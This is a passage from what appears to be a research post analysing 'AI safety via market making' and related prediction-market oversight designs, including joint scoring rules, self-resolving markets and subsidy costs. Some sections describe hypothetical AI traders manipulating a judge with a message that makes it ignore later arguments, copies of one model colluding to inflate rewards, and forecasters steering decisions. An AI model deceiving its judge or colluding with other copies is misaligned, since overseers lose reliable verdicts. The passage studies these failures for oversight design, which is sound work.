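Later corrections are useless if the first message persuades the judge to ignore them. Ofer's example is a judge who stops reading, and the discussion of *AI safety via market making* includes a cruder version in which the judge gets a message to run out of the room. The judge never reads what Adv writes next, so M's prediction stays the same. Someone objected that Adv doesn't write to the judge directly and that M answers only after its predictions have settled. The commenter who gave the example replied that no real person has to leave the room, because M could settle on a prediction that the judge would leave.

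For example, suppose M's price starts at 0.30 and Adv finds a message that moves the judge to 0.95 and makes the judge distrust everything that follows. Adv earns 0.65 at the first step. No later argument moves the judge, so nobody can earn anything by exposing the message, and the price stays at 0.95. Hubinger treats a stable price as a sign that the judge has finished reflecting, but the price can also be stable because a message has made the judge ignore further arguments.

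Ofer thought that debate has the same problem. The critics that Kenton and colleagues trained told the judge that it must reject a solution, which suggests that training can push models in this direction.

An overseer could require the judge to read every message, or show the later messages to a second judge who hasn't seen the first message. Either change would stop a message that works by ending the conversation, but not a false argument that remains convincing after the judge has read all the replies.

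### Collusion between copies of one model

In the marginal value mechanism, the payments to all copies of the AI add up to the total improvement the judge believes it has received, minus the cost of the messages. Copies that care about their combined income should therefore try to make the judge believe this improvement is as large as possible. In the forecasting example, the copies together earn 0.31 if they stop after the first fact, but only 0.04 if one of them adds the second.

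As a defence, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh leave the number of copies open, so that a newcomer can profit by exposing the group. But the newcomer is the same model with the same information. If it cares about the group's income, it will stay silent, because speaking would reduce that income by 0.27. Even a selfish newcomer may stay silent if it expects the other copies to reason exactly as it does. It may then conclude that either all of them will keep the agreement or none will, and that it earns more on average if they keep it. So the defence works only if each copy cares about its own reward and treats the others' choices as fixed.

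Traders built from different models would be less likely to share a plan. But they would need enough of the same information to recognise what the first group had left out, and a weaker or less informed model might lack it.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also affect the event it predicts. For example, a forecast of high inflation may change how people spend, which affects inflation. Researchers call this performative prediction. It undermines proper scoring rules, which guarantee honesty only if the forecast doesn't influence the outcome.

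Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. Any forecast above 70% therefore lowers the risk to 20%, and any other forecast leaves it at 90%, so no forecast can be accurate. The forecaster's expected Brier penalties are:

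| Forecast | Extra care | Actual risk | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 90% | 0.58 |
| 70% | No | 90% | 0.13 |
| 71% | Yes | 20% | 0.42 |
| 90% | Yes | 20% | 0.65 |

The forecaster does best by reporting exactly 70%, the highest forecast at which the patient gets no extra care. Without that care, the patient has a 90% risk of death.

The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts of the risk of death, one with extra care and one without. The honest forecasts are 20% with extra care and 90% without. Given these, the hospital provides the care, and the forecaster expects a penalty of 0.16. But if the forecaster says the risk with extra care is 95%, the hospital withholds it and scores the forecast for no extra care, which has an expected penalty of 0.09. Outcomes are easier to predict at a 90% risk than at a 20% risk, so the forecaster gains by steering the hospital away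 from extra care. An earlier result, which Hudson set out to overcome, shows that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can fix this for a single forecaster if the decision maker always picks the option that looks best.

### Joint scoring rules

Hudson's remedy is to use at least two forecasters and score each one relative to the others. With n forecasters, forecaster i receives

S_i = s_i − (sum of the other forecasters' scores)/(n − 1),

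where s_i is its ordinary score for the option that the decision maker chose. The scores always add up to zero. An outcome that is easy to predict helps every forecaster equally, so nobody gains by bringing it about.

Suppose two forecasters advise the hospital, which uses the more favourable forecast for each option. One says that the risk with extra care is 20%, and the other says 95%. The hospital believes the first and provides the care. The second forecaster's expected Brier penalty is 0.56 higher than the first's, and it loses that difference under the joint rule. Understating a risk doesn't work either. A forecaster who says that the risk without extra care is only 5% can persuade the hospital to withhold it, but will then lose 0.72 to a forecaster who said 90%.

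Hudson proves that under these rules the decision maker picks the best option in every equilibrium, and that only zero-sum scoring can achieve this. In a toy environment, models trained this way did not learn to manipulate outcomes. Zero-sum training also removed manipulation that models had already learned, faster than taking away the original incentive did.

The main theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities and acts for itself. Two copies of one model can't extract anything from the hospital by colluding, because their scores always add up to zero. But if both tell the same lie, each scores zero, just as if both had been honest. A pair that wanted a particular decision for some other reason could therefore bring it about without lowering their scores.

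M in market making is also a performative forecaster, because its predictions influence Adv's arguments, which in turn influence the judge's verdict. Scoring two market makers against each other on the same verdict might remove M's incentive to make the judge predictable, but the verdict could still be false.

### Experiments with human traders

People have often tried to manipulate prediction markets, but it is hard to tell from historical cases how well they succeeded, because nobody knows what the price would otherwise have been. Experiments avoid this problem by comparing markets with and without manipulators. In 2006 Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter paid some traders in a laboratory market extra for pushing the price up. Prices remained about as accurate as in markets without manipulators, because the other traders expected the bias and adjusted the prices at which they were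 willing to trade.

In 2013 Cary Deck, Shengle Lin and Porter tested well-funded traders whose only goal was manipulation. They found that these traders could make the price uninformative and mislead people who based their forecasts on it.

Laboratory studies can usually run only a handful of markets, often with students trading on artificial questions. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, instead placed random bets in 817 markets on Manifold, a website where users bet with a currency that they could donate to charity but not cash out. They bought shares in one group of markets until the price had risen by 5 percentage points, pushed the price down by 5 points in another group, and left a third alone. They skipped markets where moving the price this far would have cost more than 200 units of the site's currency (about $2).

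The trades opened a gap of 10 points between the average prices of the first two groups. The gap shrank to 7.5 points after a week and 6.9 after 30 days, but it was still 5.6 points after 60 days, even though the bets contained no information. In an earlier study of racetrack betting, the effect of random bets vanished within about 20 minutes. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that the effect of their bets lasted partly because a 5-point change still left the price looking plausible, so a larger change might have been less effective.

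Some markets were harder to manipulate than others. The table gives the gap after one week, in percentage points:

| Feature of the market | Gap in markets with more of it | Gap in markets with less of it |
|---|---|---|
| Trading in the previous 24 hours | 4.9 | 8.1 |
| Same question on the forecasting site Metaculus | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Number of traders | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| Number of comments | 6.9 | 8.4 |

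Only the difference for recent trading was significant at the usual 5% level. Such features may also be correlated with others that matter more, so these comparisons don't prove what makes a market robust.

Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 markets that used a currency convertible into dollars. They moved prices by 4 points, which cost an average of $15.72 per market. Other traders again corrected part of the change, but prices in the two groups still differed. They had decided in advance to follow prices for only a week, because a sample this small could not reliably show longer-lasting effects.

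### What carries over to AI traders

The results for people depend partly on how traders respond to prices. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, a trader may treat the current price as evidence and adjust its own belief to

λ · price + (1 − λ) · original belief.

In simulations with eleven traders who relied only on their prior beliefs (λ = 0), which varied widely, the price eventually recovered about 40% of a 5-point change. If traders accept every price as correct (λ = 1), the price never recovers. AI traders that learn to trust the market would therefore be easier to mislead.

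In the same simulations, traders who agreed were harder to manipulate. Copies of one model should have this advantage, because they would all push the price back toward the same belief. This protects the price against an outsider's bet but doesn't help when the shared belief is wrong.

Unlike the operator of a public market, a developer can also limit every trader's budget, which would rule out the wealthy manipulators that Deck, Lin and Porter studied. It can also give the traders a separate estimate of the probability, as Metaculus did for some Manifold users. That estimate has to come from a source that doesn't copy the market price, and a good source may be hard to find for claims like F.

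### A disputed settlement

These experiments tried to change prices without changing how the markets would settle. A dispute on the betting site Polymarket in March 2025 concerned the settlement itself. Traders had staked about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. The two governments did not sign an agreement until 30 April, but the market settled as "yes" in March.

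Polymarket settles disputed outcomes by a vote among the owners of a digital token called UMA. According to press reports, one owner used several accounts to cast about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its users' expectations but refused to refund them. Traders who had correctly predicted no deal by the end of March lost their money.

A human judge who settles an AI market is in a similar position to the token owners, since the traders' profits depend on the judge's decision and not directly on the facts. The judge may also be much easier to influence. In market making, Adv doesn't need to buy votes, because the judge reads its arguments before settling the claim.

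## Who settles the claims and who pays for the trading

If traders can talk a judge into the wrong verdict, an overseer may want to settle claims some other way. Real outcomes are the safest basis, but they often arrive late or never. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes settling a claim with a later trader's forecast, which works in theory if the traders have enough independent evidence. However claims are settled, a market needs a sponsor to fund the trading, because traders who care only about profit have little reason to bet against one another. The sponsor can easily cap its losses, but as an argument gets longer, the reward for finding a false step grows much more slowly than the work of finding it.

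### Four ways to settle a claim

| Settlement | What traders forecast | Result for F if nobody finds the false step |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's final opinion | What the judge will believe | "True", if the judge accepts arguments without a known flaw |
| A decisive test of a few random claims | What the test would show | "False" whenever somebody tests F |
| A later proof or outcome | What will happen | "False", if a refutation ever arrives |
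| A later trader's forecast | What a better-informed trader will think | Close to 0, if the traders know F is false and say so |

Random checks work only if each check decides a whole claim. A judge who inspects ten random steps of the argument for F will almost always find them sound. Random checks would work if traders bet on the safety of many bridges and engineers load-tested one bridge in fifty. The market would cancel the bets on the untested bridges and multiply its payments on the tested ones by fifty. With b = 100, a trader who lowers the price of F from 0.50 to 0.01 would earn about 3,400 if the engineers test that bridge. That comes to 68 on average, the same as if they tested every bridge.

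The engineers must include some bridges that the market considers unsafe. If a low price always ended a project, nobody would catch a trader who had wrongly pushed the price down. Srinivasan and colleagues mention a similar requirement for decision markets, which use prices to choose between actions. The decision maker must give every action some chance of being chosen, including those that look bad.

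Outcomes can take longer to arrive than planned. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of ways to reward forecasts that nobody can check, describes a market on whether psychology findings would hold up in a large replication project. The replications took so long that the organisers paid traders according to the final prices. Those prices predicted the right result 75% of the time. This is little evidence about how well settling on prices works, because the traders expected to be paid according to the replication results when they bet.

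### Settlement by a later trader

The simplest market without outcomes pays every trader according to the closing price. The review compares this to a financial bubble. If everybody expects the price to close at 0.90, 0.90 is the profitable forecast, whether or not the claim is true.

Srinivasan and colleagues' design makes it harder for traders to profit from such expectations:

1. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds its own private evidence and states one probability.
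2. After each forecast, the market ends with a small probability α.
3. The last forecast, r, determines the payments to all but the last k traders.
4. The last k traders receive a fixed fee.

A trader who moved the probability from p to p′ receives

b · [r ln(p′/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p))].

The trader receives what Hanson's rule would pay on average if the claim had probability r of being true, where r is the last forecast. With b = 100, a trader who raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.80 gains 33 if the last forecast is 0.90 and loses 64 if it is 0.20.

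The last trader's belief can be used in place of the truth because that trader knows everything the earlier traders revealed and more. An honest trader's best prediction of a better-informed trader's belief is its own current belief. If it expected the other's belief to be higher, it would already have raised its own.

A dishonest trader can try to influence the last forecast, since later traders learn from what it reports. Exaggeration is tempting because two extreme forecasts that agree earn more than two moderate ones. The k traders in between therefore have to bring enough new evidence to drown out a lie. Srinivasan and colleagues give a bound on how many this takes. The table applies it to simple yes-or-no evidence, for a lie that should move the expected last forecast by at most 0.01:

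| How often each trader's evidence points the right way | Traders needed in between |
|---|---|
| 90% | 11 |
| 70% | 45 |
| 60% | 149 |

The proof that honesty is an equilibrium assumes that all traders are rational and indifferent to risk, that they start from the same beliefs, and that different evidence always leads to different forecasts. It also assumes that each trader's evidence is independent of the others' once we know whether the claim is true, and that no trader's evidence is arbitrarily weak or strong.

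Other equilibria exist. All traders could repeat the same number, but then nobody improves on the previous forecast or earns anything. They could also all swap "yes" and "no", which Srinivasan and colleagues consider implausible.

If many AI systems each have separate reasons to doubt F, the price in this design could settle near 0 without a test and without anybody finding the false step, which a judge's opinion cannot achieve. But checks on individual steps violate the independence assumption, because they are more useful together than separately. Copies of one model also violate it because they tend to make the same mistakes, so 45 copies would be a poor substitute for 45 traders with separate evidence.

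### Tests without known answers

Experiments with people have tested simpler designs. Ahlstrom-Vij (2020), in *Self-resolving information markets*, compared an ordinary market with one that closed at a random time and paid out at the closing price. Participants traded on the share of black balls in an urn after seeing private draws from it. According to the review, the two markets were equally accurate, but very few participants passed the comprehension check, so they may not have understood how the markets differed. The review also describes a 2012 experiment by Slamka and colleagues with 78 people. Three markets that paid out without using outcomes did slightly worse than an ordinary one, and on yes-or-no questions they did no better than chance. Srinivasan and colleagues call testing their own design the most important next step.

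Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, trained language models using a related method called peer prediction. An answer earns a reward if reading it helps a small model predict what other models answered. This reward restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost through malicious training, even when the small model had only 135 million parameters. A language model that judged answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were over 100 times larger than the small model. However, an answer can also help predict the others because all the models share a mistake, so if an obfuscated argument convinced every model, the reward would favour the wrong answer.

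*Evidence Markets* proposes settling a claim by counting the evidence that traders submit. After collecting a set number of items, the market draws the outcome at random, with better odds for the answer that more items support. The randomness limits what traders can gain by hiding evidence, but it also makes the settlement unreliable. Suppose one trader holds a tenth of the items. To guarantee that hiding them changes the chance of "true" by at most 5 percentage points, the paper's bound requires a draw so random that a claim supported by every item settles as true only 73% of the time. Counting is also misleading for F, because 1,023 of its 1,024 steps are true.

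Peer prediction can't vet the evidence in such a market. A trader who holds shares would approve only the items that favour its bet, and one who plans to trade later would reject new items to keep the remaining subsidy for itself. *Evidence Markets* therefore has a language model decide which items to accept and lets traders stake money to challenge its decisions. This brings back a judge that the traders may be able to persuade.

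### Claims that nobody can verify or falsify

Some claims could never be settled by any observation or proof. In *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh begin with two easier cases. "Bob will die" is verifiable, so a share can pay 1 when he dies. "Bob is immortal" is falsifiable, so a share can pay 1 immediately, and its owner must return the money if Bob dies.

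A harder case is the claim that, in an endless series of versions of a program, at least one will never crash. Nobody can confirm this by observation, since a version that has run for ten years may crash tomorrow, or refute it, since a later version may never crash.

Checking the first t versions for t days, and continually increasing t, can give the wrong answer forever. For example, the claim that some whole number is at least as large as every other is false, but it holds among the numbers up to any limit t, because t is the largest of them. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no computable payment rule approaches the right value for every claim if claims may contain four alternating layers of "there is" and "for every".

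Their solution turns each share into a game. The owner of a share in a "there is" claim chooses examples, and the share becomes a share in the claim about those examples. For a "for every" claim, the opponent chooses the cases. In the program example, the owner might name version 12 and the opponent day 900, and the share then pays 1 if version 12 runs for 900 days without crashing. The share's price is what traders will pay to play the game. This closely resembles recursive debate.

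A claim's price converges to 1 if some program playing the owner's side can beat every opposing program, and to 0 if some program playing the opponent can always win. The price also converges for all other claims, but nobody has shown what it converges to.

The logical-induction market also prices these claims, but only proofs in a chosen formal theory can settle them. If the theory neither proves nor refutes a claim, the claim's price still converges, but no settlement shows whether that price was right. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh add that this market doesn't account for the connection between "there is an x with property P" and the claims about each particular x. Its traders also can't bet on whether the formal theory is trustworthy, and it doesn't extend easily to claims about the physical world.

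The game doesn't remove the problem of the unfindable flaw. Someone who bets against "every one of the 1,024 steps is true" may choose all the steps as cases, but then somebody has to check them all. If the judge can make only one check, the trader must guess which step is false, and loses 1,023 times out of 1,024. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh warn that prices may be skewed when one side's moves take more computation than the other's. They suggest a separate market where traders can buy good players, so that the cost of playing can be added to the probability estimate.

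### Why trading needs a subsidy

Suppose one AI system offers to buy shares in F at 0.60. A second system, which considers F 50% likely, would gain 0.10 per share on its own estimate by selling. But the offer suggests that the buyer has information the second system lacks. If both systems started from the same beliefs and care only about profit, the second should expect to lose by selling, and refuse.

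Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved the no-trade theorem in 1982. As *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) summarises it, if traders start from the same beliefs and have already shared their risks efficiently, new information can't lead them to agree on another trade.

People trade anyway, partly because they start from different beliefs or interpret the same news differently. But different starting beliefs don't always lead to trade. *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (2025) gives the exact conditions under which traders with different starting beliefs still can't knowingly disagree about a share's value. Copies of one model start from the same beliefs, so the original theorem probably describes them better than it describes people.

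*A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012) explains how a sponsor gets around the theorem. If the market maker expects to lose money, the traders as a group expect to gain, and even a single trader has a reason to reveal what it knows.

### The sponsor's maximum loss

Suppose a series of traders moves the probability of the actual outcome from p₀ to p₁, then to p₂ and so on up to p_T. Hanson's market maker pays them a total of

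b · [ln(p₁/p₀) + ln(p₂/p₁) + … + ln(p_T/p_(T−1))] = b · ln(p_T/p₀),

because all the intermediate terms cancel. If the market has n possible outcomes and opens with equal probabilities, p₀ is 1/n. The final probability p_T can't be higher than 1, so the sponsor loses at most

b · ln n.

With b = 100, a yes-or-no claim costs at most about 69. For 1,024 separate claims, the limit is about 71,000.

Most of that money would reward traders for reporting that each step is very probably true, which everybody already knows. If the markets open at 1,023/1,024 instead and exactly one step is false, the sponsor pays at most 693 on the false step and about 0.10 on each true one, for a total of at most about 793. Using a single market to predict which of the 1,024 steps is false costs the sponsor at most 693.

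### Prices for linked claims

If nobody knows how many steps are false, a joint market needs an outcome for each of the 2^1,024 combinations of true and false steps, but its maximum loss is still only 100 · ln(2^1,024), or about 71,000. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008), in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*, credit Hanson with observing that a joint market needs no larger subsidy than separate ones. A joint market also has the advantage that a trade on one claim immediately changes the prices of related claims.

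Those prices are hard to calculate. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues proved that the calculation is #P-hard even if traders can bet only on pairs such as "A or B". This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

Calculating prices involves counting the combinations of events that make a claim true. Suppose a market covers two events, A and B, and a trader buys b · ln 4 shares of "A or B". The pricing formula gives a weight of 4 to each of the three combinations in which the claim is true, and a weight of 1 to the remaining one. The weights add up to 13. Dividing by 4 and rounding down gives 3, the number of combinations that make the claim true. With many such claims and suitably large purchases, the number of combinations that make all the claims true at once can be calculated from the total. Counting those combinations is #P-hard,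 and anyone who could calculate the prices quickly could also count them quickly.

*Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* extends the result to a wider class of market makers, so a different pricing formula may not help. Even simple bets on a horse race, such as "horse A finishes third", are #P-hard to price, although matching buyers with sellers is easy.

Some special cases are manageable. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues give an approximate method for rankings that bounds the sponsor's loss, and earlier work found exact prices for bets on how far a team will get in a knockout tournament. The 1,024-step argument is also easy, because exactly one step is false and so there are only 1,024 possible outcomes. But the sponsor has to know in advance that only one step is false. In an ordinary argument, several steps may be false and many may depend on the same assumption, so the general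 problem still applies.

### What finding the false step pays

In the market on which step is false, each step opens at 1/1,024. A trader who finds the false one raises its price to 1 and earns 100 · ln 1,024, or 693. A blind search takes up to 1,024 checks. The reward grows with the logarithm of the argument's length, while the search grows with the length itself:

| Steps in the argument | Reward for finding the false one | Longest blind search | Reward per check |
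|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 277 | 16 | 17 |
| 1,024 | 693 | 1,024 | 0.68 |
| 32,768 | 1,040 | 32,768 | 0.03 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,386 | 1,048,576 | 0.001 |

Doubling the length adds only 69 to the reward but doubles the search. The sponsor could raise b to compensate, but if the reward has to cover the longest blind search, the sponsor's maximum loss is as large as the cost of checking every step, and it might as well pay for the checks directly. The market saves money only if some trader can find the error more quickly, and the sponsor doesn't need to know which trader that is.

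The search also depends on traders planning ahead, so the myopia that would stop them from bluffing also stops the search. Suppose each check costs 1. A trader who searches the 1,024 steps privately spends about 512 on average and then earns 693. A myopic trader makes a check only if it expects that check to pay for itself. The first check is worth just 0.77 on average, so a myopic trader never starts.

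A trader who knows only that some step is false earns nothing in this market, because the prices already reflect that. The trader can still earn up to 69 by selling F itself from a price of 0.50 if something eventually settles F as false.

None of the newer designs solves the problem of search costs. Srinivasan and colleagues leave the case where traders must pay for information to future work, and *Evidence Markets* assumes that traders already have their evidence. An experiment in the review suggests that how bets are settled affects how hard people search. Participants had to identify which of two boxes was the right one, and could do extra unpaid work to draw a marble from that box. Those who bet on the real answer did the most extra work, followed by those whose bets depended on other participants' answers, and then those who were paid a flat fee.

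### Traders paid in training reward

If the traders are models in training, their reward is only a number in the training algorithm. The developer can give a reward of 693 as easily as a reward of 7, so the subsidy is free and the no-trade theorem is no obstacle. The developer also doesn't have to collect money from losing traders. Checking steps still takes computation, and settling claims still takes a judge's time or a real test.

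The difficulty of finding a false step also weakens the training signal. Suppose a model checks ten random steps in each training episode and receives a reward of 693 if it finds the false one. This happens in about 1% of episodes, so the average reward is 6.8, with a standard deviation of 68. After 100 episodes, the standard error is still about as large as the average. If the model checks one step per episode, reaching that point takes about 1,000 episodes. A larger b doesn't help, because it scales the average reward and the noise equally. Prover-estimator debate has the same problem when its reward gap is small.

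Settling only a random sample of claims also makes the training signal rarer. If engineers test one claim in fifty, training takes about fifty times as many episodes, although the total number of tests stays about the same.

Settling claims by a later forecast can reduce the noise. An event with a 70% chance settles as either 0 or 1, so a good forecaster can look bad through bad luck. *WOMAC* (2025) scored people in two forecasting competitions against a combined forecast calculated afterwards. These scores predicted accuracy on other questions better than scores based on the actual outcomes did. The researchers used real outcomes to tune the combined forecast, though the exact setting made little difference. The method works only if the combined forecast is close to the truth. If the traders all believe F, settling claims by a later forecast steadily rewards them for being wrong.
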